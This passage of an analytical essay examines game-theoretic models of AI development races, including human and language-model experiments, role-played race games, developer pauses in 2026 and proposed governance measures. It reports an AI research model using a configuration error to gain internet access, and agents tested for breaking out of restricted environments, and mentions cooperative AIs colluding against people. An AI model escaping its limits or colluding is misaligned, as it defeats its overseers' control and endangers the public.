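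Fernández Domingos and Han conclude from these results that policy should reduce competitive pressure and promote cooperation, as well as address individual risk. Their evidence supports part of this, because if people copy unsafe choices, preventing the first one may also prevent later ones. But every pair competed for the same prize under the same rules, so the experiment can't show what would happen with less competition. To find out, researchers would need to vary the size of the prize or let some pairs make binding promises.

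The experiment also leaves out the shared disaster that gives players a reason for restraint in most AI race models. A setback hurts only the winner, so a player can be better off losing. With a maximum risk of 90%, two players who are always unsafe expect 6.8 points each. A player who is safe in the first round and unsafe afterwards would lose to an always-unsafe rival by half a step and keep 16.6 points.

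Fernández Domingos and Han also built a new version of the evolutionary model that includes a strategy of starting unsafe and then copying the rival. In its standard form, the model predicts unsafe play 99% of the time at the lowest risk level, 98% at the middle one and 2% at the highest. People's behaviour changed far less between risk levels. The model's predictions come closer to that behaviour when it includes more randomness, but this is weak support for its mechanism, because players who picked among its four strategies at random would be unsafe half the time. Adding randomness therefore moves the predictions towards the human figures, whatever caused people to play as they did.

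### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, gave the same race to seven language models, each playing against itself. In the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano chose unsafe development 17% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22%, Claude Opus 5 33% and GPT-5.4-nano 54%. Three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%. Humans chose it 56% of the time.

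GPT-5.4-nano is close to the human average but doesn't play like a person. In a statistical model that predicts each choice from the state of the race, the rival's last choice accounts for 48% of the predictive weight for people and 7% for GPT-5.4-nano. People also varied much more than most of the language models. Pham and colleagues grouped the opening rounds into eleven common patterns, and people showed all eleven, while every record from Claude Opus 5 fit one of two.

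Claude Opus 5 nearly always played unsafe at the lowest risk level and almost never did at the highest. If it played equally often at each level, its average unsafe rate of 33% implies that it also played safe at the middle one. In the payoff table above, two identical players who play this way get the better joint result at every level. This would be sensible against a copy of oneself, but a real developer can't assume that its rival will make the same choice.

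Pham and colleagues changed the language models' instructions to describe how much risk the company's executive was willing to take. Moving from the most cautious description to the boldest raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, measured attitudes to risk had almost no relation to unsafe play. A modeller who used language models in place of people could therefore get very different results by changing one description.

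A model may also give a valid answer without following the game. Pham and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that is not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but it correctly updated the state of the race only 22% of the time and correctly calculated expected payoffs only 17% of the time. Larger models may do better, but this test doesn't establish how well the seven understood the race.

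### Choices in standard games

In *GT-HARMBENCH*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 language models on single decisions instead of a repeated race. They used GPT-5.1 to turn entries from a database of AI risks into 1,535 scenarios, each built around one of six simple games. In one scenario, a defence minister decides whether to limit autonomous weapons while a rival state faces the same choice. For the main results, each model played both sides. The table shows how often the two players reached the highest possible total payoff.

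| Game | Average of 15 models | Claude 4.5 Opus | GPT-5.2 | Grok 4.1 Fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 47% | 98% | 59% | 2% |
| Stag hunt | 57% | 70% | 31% | 20% |
| Chicken | 77% | 92% | 91% | 54% |
| All six games | 61% | 87% | 63% | 35% |

A self-interested player has more reason to cooperate in a stag hunt than in a prisoner's dilemma. Yet five of the 15 models, including Claude 4.5 Opus and GPT-5.2, reached the best joint outcome more often in the prisoner's dilemma. The stories seem to influence these models more than the payoffs do. When Cobben and colleagues removed the stories and left only the payoffs, the models made the self-interested choice in 91% of prisoner's dilemmas on average.

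Cobben and colleagues also tested changes to the rules. Private recommendations from a trusted mediator raised the share of best outcomes by 31 percentage points across the six games. In chicken, however, contracts increased crashes from 6% to 38%, and non-binding messages increased them to 26%. Models that expected the other side to swerve often drove straight on. This resembles Clifton's concern that the ability to commit can make conflict worse.

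These results give little reason to use language models as stand-ins for a government or a company's board. Researchers can still use the models to find flaws in an experiment before they pay people to take part. The tests are more relevant to AI systems that will make decisions or advise decision-makers. Such systems will often face a different model, however, and when Cobben and colleagues paired different models, the share of best choices fell by an average of six percentage points. All 15 models date from 2025 or earlier, and their successors may choose differently.

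### Role-played races

People who play a government or company in an exercise can bargain, lie and invent moves that a modeller didn't think of. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 sessions of one such exercise, Intelligence Rising, held between September 2020 and July 2024. Teams play the United States, China and leading technology companies. In each turn, which represents two years, they choose policies and divide their research effort, in secret if they wish. A facilitator decides what follows, using dice for uncertain results such as whether the most advanced AI is safe.

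Companies usually raced one another, and governments struggled to keep up. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked to stop the leader from finishing. Teams rarely agreed to slow down or to develop the most advanced AI jointly, and when they did, they often broke the agreement. No team delayed deploying the most advanced AI because of an imminent safety concern, although facilitators offered that choice in almost every game. The players were unusually well informed. In at least 25 of the 43 games, most participants worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so.

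The rules helped to produce much of this behaviour:

| What happened | What in the design encouraged it |
|---|---|
| Companies outpaced governments | The designers made this the default unless governments acted early |
| Several teams finished at once | Everyone moves simultaneously, in turns of two years |
| Nobody delayed deployment | Teams have victory conditions, and nothing follows the final turn |
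| Teams broke agreements | Facilitators may ask each team in secret whether it wants to defect |

The final turn matters for the same reason as the last round of a repeated game. Players also know that a bad dice roll won't kill anyone. Their refusal to delay shows that knowing about the danger isn't enough to make people cautious in a competitive game, but it can't show how often real executives would refuse.

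The record is also limited. It relies on the memories of three facilitators who also helped design the game, and they completed a report form for only 17 of the 43 sessions. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that the facilitators may have steered the stories.

The exercise is more useful for finding what a model leaves out. Theft of AI systems and research secrets was among the most common events in the games, and it could change who was ahead near the end of a game. US elections sometimes brought in a president who abandoned earlier agreements. Most of the models described so far include neither. Game designers could also test their own rules by running some sessions without a known final turn and counting how often teams delay.

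### What developers did in 2026

In September 2026, one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and the company paused training of its most capable models. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI blocked internet access and had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. It fixed the flaws they found and resumed training on 1 October, less than a month after the pause began. On 30 November, Anthropic announced the delay of at least six weeks described at the start. No binding agreement required either company to stop.

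If racing means developing as fast as possible whatever happens, both decisions are evidence against it. But a company that wants to win also has reason to repair a fault that could ruin it. In Gan's baseline, a developer that delays alone for a month loses 2.75% of its expected payoff. It should accept that loss if the repair cuts the total hazard by more than 2.75 percentage points, even if its rivals continue at full speed.

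OpenAI's pause fits this explanation because it covered only the most capable models, ended soon after the repairs, and didn't depend on any rival stopping too. The pause is therefore weak evidence for the kind of pacing in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, where each firm holds back because the other does. It is clearer evidence against the assumption that firms know the hazard from the start. In models that assume this, an incident changes nothing, but OpenAI stopped because it had learned something about its own systems.

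The episode also shows that a change of course can take weeks to become public. OpenAI announced on 23 October that it had resumed training 22 days earlier. A rival that had paused in response and relied on public statements would have waited three weeks longer than OpenAI did. METR and another outside evaluator, Redwood Research, had some access to the company and reported several new weaknesses in its internal systems, but they hadn't verified the repairs OpenAI said it had made.

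Modellers could learn more from Anthropic's delay, because it is longer and the company announced it in advance. If Anthropic is slowing down in the hope that others will follow, it should speed up again once it sees them using the time to overtake it. If it considers the danger high enough to slow down alone, it should keep delaying for as long as its safety work requires, whatever its rivals do. A delay that ends after six weeks would fit either explanation if the safety work had also finished by then. It would be easier to tell the two apart if a rival was about to take the lead while the work was unfinished.

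## Using the models to choose interventions

Several models remain plausible given the companies' behaviour in 2026, so a government or funder has to choose between interventions without knowing which model is right. It can do this in six steps.

1. Name the variable that the intervention moves, such as the detection lag or the capability gap.
2. Work out what that variable does in each plausible model.
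3. Check whether the change is large enough to carry the game across a threshold.
4. Ask whether the change would have come about anyway.
5. Look for harm to other variables.
6. Prefer an intervention that helps in several models to one that does best in a single model.

The third step matters because thresholds make small effects hard to compare. In the stag hunt with the larger danger, a player pauses only if it thinks its rival is at least 47% likely to pause. A summit that raises this estimate from 20% to 40% doesn't change the player's decision, but one that raises it from 40% to 50% leads the player to pause instead of race. Two interventions may therefore work in combination even if neither would work alone.

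The fourth step often shrinks the estimate. If companies are 70% likely to build a monitoring tool for themselves, a grant for the same tool achieves only 30% of what it appears to.

For the fifth step, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* provides a useful checklist, rating four courses for AI development for the risk of loss of control, misuse, war and the entrenchment of bad conditions, such as a stable global dictatorship. A US national project rates low on misuse, since few people would have the technology, but high on the other three. A standoff based on sabotage rates medium on loss of control and high on war. These ratings are the judgements of an institute that favours a halt, though it rates even the halt medium on entrenchment.

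An intervention can be worth choosing even when the models disagree about its effect. If it lowers the chance of disaster by 10 percentage points in one model and raises it by 5 in another, it helps on average as long as the first model has more than a 1 in 3 chance of being the right one. If it raised the chance of disaster by 30 points in the second model, the first would need more than a 3 in 4 chance.

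### Eight interventions compared

| Intervention | Variable it moves | Where it helps | Where it fails or does harm | Same direction in every model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster safety research | Speed of safety research | Firms can sustain pacing at lower hazards (Fudenberg and Koh) | Companies turn the gain into speed (Modeling Cooperation) | No |
| Verification | Detection lag | Firms can sustain pacing in the middle region (Fudenberg and Koh) | Faster detection can break an agreed stop when trust is low (*Racing to Ruin*) | No |
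| Common rule on speed | Every developer's speed | Risk falls from 75% to 5.8% (Gan) | Delay only prolongs the danger if safety research achieves nothing (Gan) | No |
| Safety audits | Safety effort | Risk falls somewhat (Gan) | The reward for speed stays the same (Gan) | Yes, but the effect may be small |
| Safety subsidies | Cost of safety | Safe development pays better (Han and colleagues) | Developers may use cheaper compute to race (Jensen and colleagues) | No |
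| Technology sharing | Capability gap | A laggard may give up the race in return (Stafford and Trager) | Deployment comes sooner (Kapelko) | No |
| Export controls that widen the lead | Capability gap | The leader can afford more safety (Armstrong and colleagues) | The leader may refuse to wait (Fudenberg and Koh), or the follower may attack (Powell) | No |
| Fewer developers | Number of players | Each has less reason to race (Gan) | Risk can rise if each team knows its own capability (Armstrong and colleagues) | No, though most models favour it |

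The models usually disagree because of one assumption that a modeller can identify. For safety research, that assumption is how developers respond to the extra safety. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, pacing firms speed up only as far as the safety research allows, so the risk stays at zero. In Gan's model, safety research is never far enough ahead to remove the danger. If it became 25% more effective and developers kept to the same speed, the chance of disaster would fall from 75% to 63%. But developers speed up by raising research from 50% to 61% of their compute, so the chance falls only to 66%.

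The models have different implications for export controls because they give the leader different uses for its lead. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when capabilities are public, the leader can use its lead to take precautions and still win. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader earns profits from the lead itself, and loses the lead by slowing down. With their usual values, a hazard of 0.9 and a three-year unit of time, a leader that is level with safety research will wait for a rival that is up to about ten months of full-speed development behind. If the lead is longer, it keeps racing, even if it is sure that the rival would pace after catching up. A government that tightens export controls to lengthen the lead, so that the leader can take precautions and still win, could therefore make the leader less willing to slow down.

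Verification can backfire in *Racing to Ruin* because a firm in that model can never resume development once it stops. When firms can resume, faster detection lets them punish a breach, which favours restraint. A modeller should therefore check whether a company could reverse the pause in question, as it easily could with most pauses in training.

Subsidies also need to be described more exactly, because paying a company only for safe conduct makes racing relatively less attractive, whereas cheaper compute helps with both safety and racing.

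Gan's calibration gives a 53% chance of disaster with two developers, 75% with three and 81% with four or five. These figures are based on each of N developers contributing 1/N of the industry's hazard at a given speed. If each contributes a fixed amount instead, the total risk still rises with each added developer, up to five, although each may race less hard.

### Safety research or faster detection?

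Suppose a funder can pay for one of two things. Funding more safety research would raise the speed of that research, g, from 0.5 to 0.55, where 1 is the full speed of capability development. Funding embedded evaluators would cut the detection lag from six months to one month. The other values are as before: α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and a time unit of three years. Firms can sustain pacing only if the lag is at most L*, which the earlier formula gives for each hazard.

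| Hazard per unit | L* with g = 0.5 | L* with g = 0.55 | Better purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | No lag is short enough | No lag is short enough | Neither is enough alone |
| 0.55 | 1.5 months | 3.6 months | Detection |
| 0.65 | 5.0 months | 8.3 months | Either is enough |
| 0.9 | 22 months | Any lag | Safety research |
| 1.2 | Any lag | Any lag | Safety research |

At a hazard of 0.45, firms race however well they can see each other, so faster detection has no effect. Only safety research can change the game, and this grant is too small to fund enough of it. g would have to reach about 0.66 with a six-month detection lag, but only 0.58 with a one-month lag. Faster detection is therefore valuable only as a second purchase, after safety research.

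At 0.55, the extra safety research makes pacing more robust, but firms still can't sustain it if a breach can stay hidden for six months. Cutting the lag to one month makes pacing sustainable. At 0.65, either intervention is enough, though safety research is slightly better because it lets firms grow faster while they pace. At 0.9 and above, firms could already sustain pacing with the six-month lag, so faster detection adds little, while safety research still increases how fast they can advance safely.

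A funder that doesn't know the hazard can compare the range of hazards over which each purchase makes pacing possible. Detection does this between about 0.53 and 0.67, and the safety grant between 0.60 and 0.67. Detection is the better choice if the funder considers all of these values about equally likely. A safety grant twice as large would raise g to 0.6, cover almost the same range as detection, and also help at higher hazards. The choice would then depend on the costs of each, which have to be estimated outside the model.

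Neither purchase guarantees restraint, since joint racing remains an equilibrium at every lag.

The comparison also needs checking in other models. In the low-trust example from *Racing to Ruin*, the damage came from cutting a lag of several years to about one year. Cutting the lag from six months to one month stays within the range where a firm gains by stopping first, so the model gives no reason to avoid this purchase.

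### Would work on AI conflict make a difference?

For technical work on conflict between AI systems, such as training them not to be spiteful, the fourth step has a more exact form. Clifton and colleagues set two necessary conditions for this work to make a difference:

- AI systems won't always avoid costly conflict without it.
- Intent alignment is either insufficient or unnecessary for reducing conflict that overseers wouldn't endorse.

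The first condition fails if conflict leaves the systems worse off and any system capable of starting a conflict is also capable of avoiding it. The second holds if alignment is either insufficient or unnecessary for preventing unendorsed conflict. If alignment is insufficient, work on conflict can improve even a system that tries to do what its overseer wants, and if it is unnecessary, the work can still help when developers have failed to align the system. The work is redundant only if alignment is both sufficient and necessary, in which case the money should go to alignment.

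Suppose a funder thinks the first condition is 60% likely to hold and the second is 50% likely if the first does. Work on conflict then has at most a 30% chance of mattering, however good the particular project is. Clifton and colleagues expect most disagreements to be about probabilities like these, since few people would claim that the conditions can't hold. They also warn that AI systems that are better at cooperating could collude against people, a risk they leave for others to assess.

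In its *2025 Plans*, the Center on Long-Term Risk also planned to study when and how interventions robustly reduce the risk of suffering on an astronomical scale, which it called "strategic readiness". To identify the conditions in which to act, its researchers would forecast near-term AI progress, plan for different scenarios and model the effects of interventions.

The worked case shows why timing matters. A funder that believes the hazard is 0.45 today but will rise to 0.55 as AI becomes more capable shouldn't expect faster detection to restrain anyone yet. It could still negotiate access for evaluators now, because building the detection system after the hazard has risen might take too long. The Center's plans set out a research programme but don't yet name interventions that pass such a test.

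### When cooperation does harm

Cooperation between developers can speed up a race. Kapelko's June 2026 paper adds deals to Tan's model of deployment. In a deal, two developers share computing power, data or discoveries, which makes each one's AI more valuable and brings both closer to deploying it.

Suppose each developer's AI is worth 1.2, its value grows by 10% a year, and both rush to deploy when it reaches 1.56, the preemption threshold in the earlier example. That takes 32 months. A deal that raises both values to 1.32 shortens the wait to 20 months. If safety improves at the rate assumed earlier, developers who would have been 80% sure of safety after 32 months are only 73% sure after 20.

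Kapelko's remedy is a regulator that finds developers with compatible resources, draws up the deal between them and charges a fee equal to the harm from the acceleration. Developers take part because arranging a deal themselves would cost them more. The regulator spends the fees on alignment research, which can eventually eliminate the "suicide region", where developers deploy despite expecting a loss.

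The fee can be too high for developers to accept, a problem Kapelko doesn't resolve. If each developer loses 10 in a disaster, as in the earlier example, the paper's formula gives a fee of about 1.3, but the deal adds only 0.24 to the two developers' combined value, so they would refuse it. Their refusal would prevent a harmful deal but leave the research fund empty. A fee low enough to attract them would cover only a fraction of the harm. (The formula seems to count the acceleration twice, by applying both developers' gains to one of them, but half the fee would still be too high.) In this example, the scheme can charge the full fee and still raise money only if each developer's loss in a disaster is less than about 1.9.

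Kapelko examines what happens if some of the money for alignment research ends up improving capabilities. Above a critical share, safety can't catch up before the leading developer deploys, however many deals are made. In a stricter version of the model, if any of the money improves capabilities, making too many deals does more harm than good. The regulator would therefore have to screen research projects for their effect on capabilities, but Kapelko accepts that there is no agreed way to do this for some kinds of research.

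Agreements can also protect established companies from competition. Fudenberg and Koh mention critics who fear that government intervention would mainly protect incumbents and their profits. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports a similar warning from Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the US competition and consumer protection agency. He opposes letting companies use safety concerns to lobby for rules that create an anti-competitive "moat".

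This objection is awkward for modellers because the danger in their models usually falls when there are fewer developers. A rule that kept out new companies might lower the chance of disaster but leave customers with higher prices and less choice, which the race models leave out. Gan suggests distinguishing limits on the pace of research from agreements on prices or output, but doesn't claim that an exemption from competition law would be harmless.

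It also helps to ask whom a rule would slow down. A cap on the largest research projects restrains the leading companies first. An audit that costs $10 million hardly affects a company with $20 billion in revenue, but takes a tenth of the revenue of one with $100 million.

### Pacing proposals from the industry

*Pacing the Frontier*, the July statement by employees of frontier companies, asks the US government to support tools that would mainly shorten the detection lag. These tools would help most where the danger is high enough for firms to benefit from joint restraint but too low for them to sustain it when breaches stay hidden. Public money could make a real difference because a company that paid for the tools alone would get little use from them unless its rivals accepted them. Neither the White House Accord nor the US-China dialogue, the two government initiatives of September 2026,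 includes a commitment to build them.

In September, Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed three steps: outside evaluators embedded in AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. These affect, respectively, the detection lag, the speed of development, and the foreign rivals that limit how long a domestic rule can last. In the models, the steps work better together than separately. Evaluators alone can't end a race at a hazard of 0.45. In Gan's calibration, a domestic rule that can delay takeoff by only 12 months leaves the chance of disaster at 47%.

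Companies have made the most progress on the first step. Anthropic committed on its own to embedded evaluators, and METR and Redwood Research had some access to OpenAI by October. On the second step, Pachocki's November proposal for common limits comes closest to Gan's common rule, but it doesn't bind anyone yet.

Gan disagrees with Fudenberg and Koh about whether a voluntary limit could last. Gan concludes that a pledge to develop at the jointly best speed would not hold, because each developer would gain by speeding up again. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can keep such a pledge if the hazard is above the lower cutoff and the firms detect breaches soon enough. The results differ because Gan's developers choose their research share once and can't respond to a breach, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms can start racing again. Pachocki's limits would therefore need legal force if breaches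 could stay hidden for long, or if the companies thought the danger too small to justify joint restraint.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI). According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the one-page voluntary agreement has four layers of checks: internal controls on the companies' models, an internal team to make sure the controls work, an independent external auditor, and an independent board committee. Baker Botts adds that the Accord has no formal enforcement mechanism.

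Gan applies the model from *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* and finds that the Accord will not slow the race. It sets no limit on speed, so each company gains as much as before from getting ahead. Audits can still reduce the danger by raising safety effort. If every developer raised its safety share from 5% to 10% of compute, the chance of disaster would fall from 75% to 67.5%, although developers would also raise research from 50% to 59%. Turning the four layers into law would make the audits compulsory but leave each company free to choose its speed.

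Gan's model doesn't measure how well the audits would work. If an auditor found a serious fault, the company might stop for repairs, as OpenAI did in September. The Accord doesn't require companies to publish the audit results, so rivals may learn little from them. If auditors also told the other signatories how fast each company was developing, the Accord would shorten the detection lag and could support pacing. Some of the Accord's effect would have happened without it, since OpenAI was already giving outside evaluators access.

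At a meeting on 3 December, the signatories agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will aim for a board committee to review compliance by then. The government's Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October, has 120 days, until about the beginning of February, to report on AI's risks and opportunities.

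### The US-China dialogue

The United States and China agreed in September to hold talks on AI, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes statements from both governments. The governments promised to exchange views on risks and benefits and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

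In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the US and China to share good practice in testing advanced models before release. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected a meeting between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen, alongside a summit on 18 and 19 November, to advance the dialogue.

An incident channel could help with private information, which is one cause of war in the bargaining models. If a data centre failed, a government could ask its rival about the failure before treating it as sabotage. The rival might lie, however, and the channel provides no way to check the answer. The channel also wouldn't stop a preventive war, which can happen even when both sides are fully informed.

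Sharing methods for testing AI systems looks safer than sharing capabilities. It could make systems in both countries less dangerous without narrowing the leader's advantage much, although a rival might learn from some tests how to make its systems more capable. The companies could still give up part of the added safety to develop AI faster.

The announced plans don't limit how fast either country develops AI or let either one inspect the other's projects. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve US leadership, which makes a joint limit unlikely soon. If the talks led to agreed ways of measuring each other's progress, they could make a common rule within the United States much more useful. If China slowed down too, American companies could delay longer than the 12 months assumed in Gan's 47% case.
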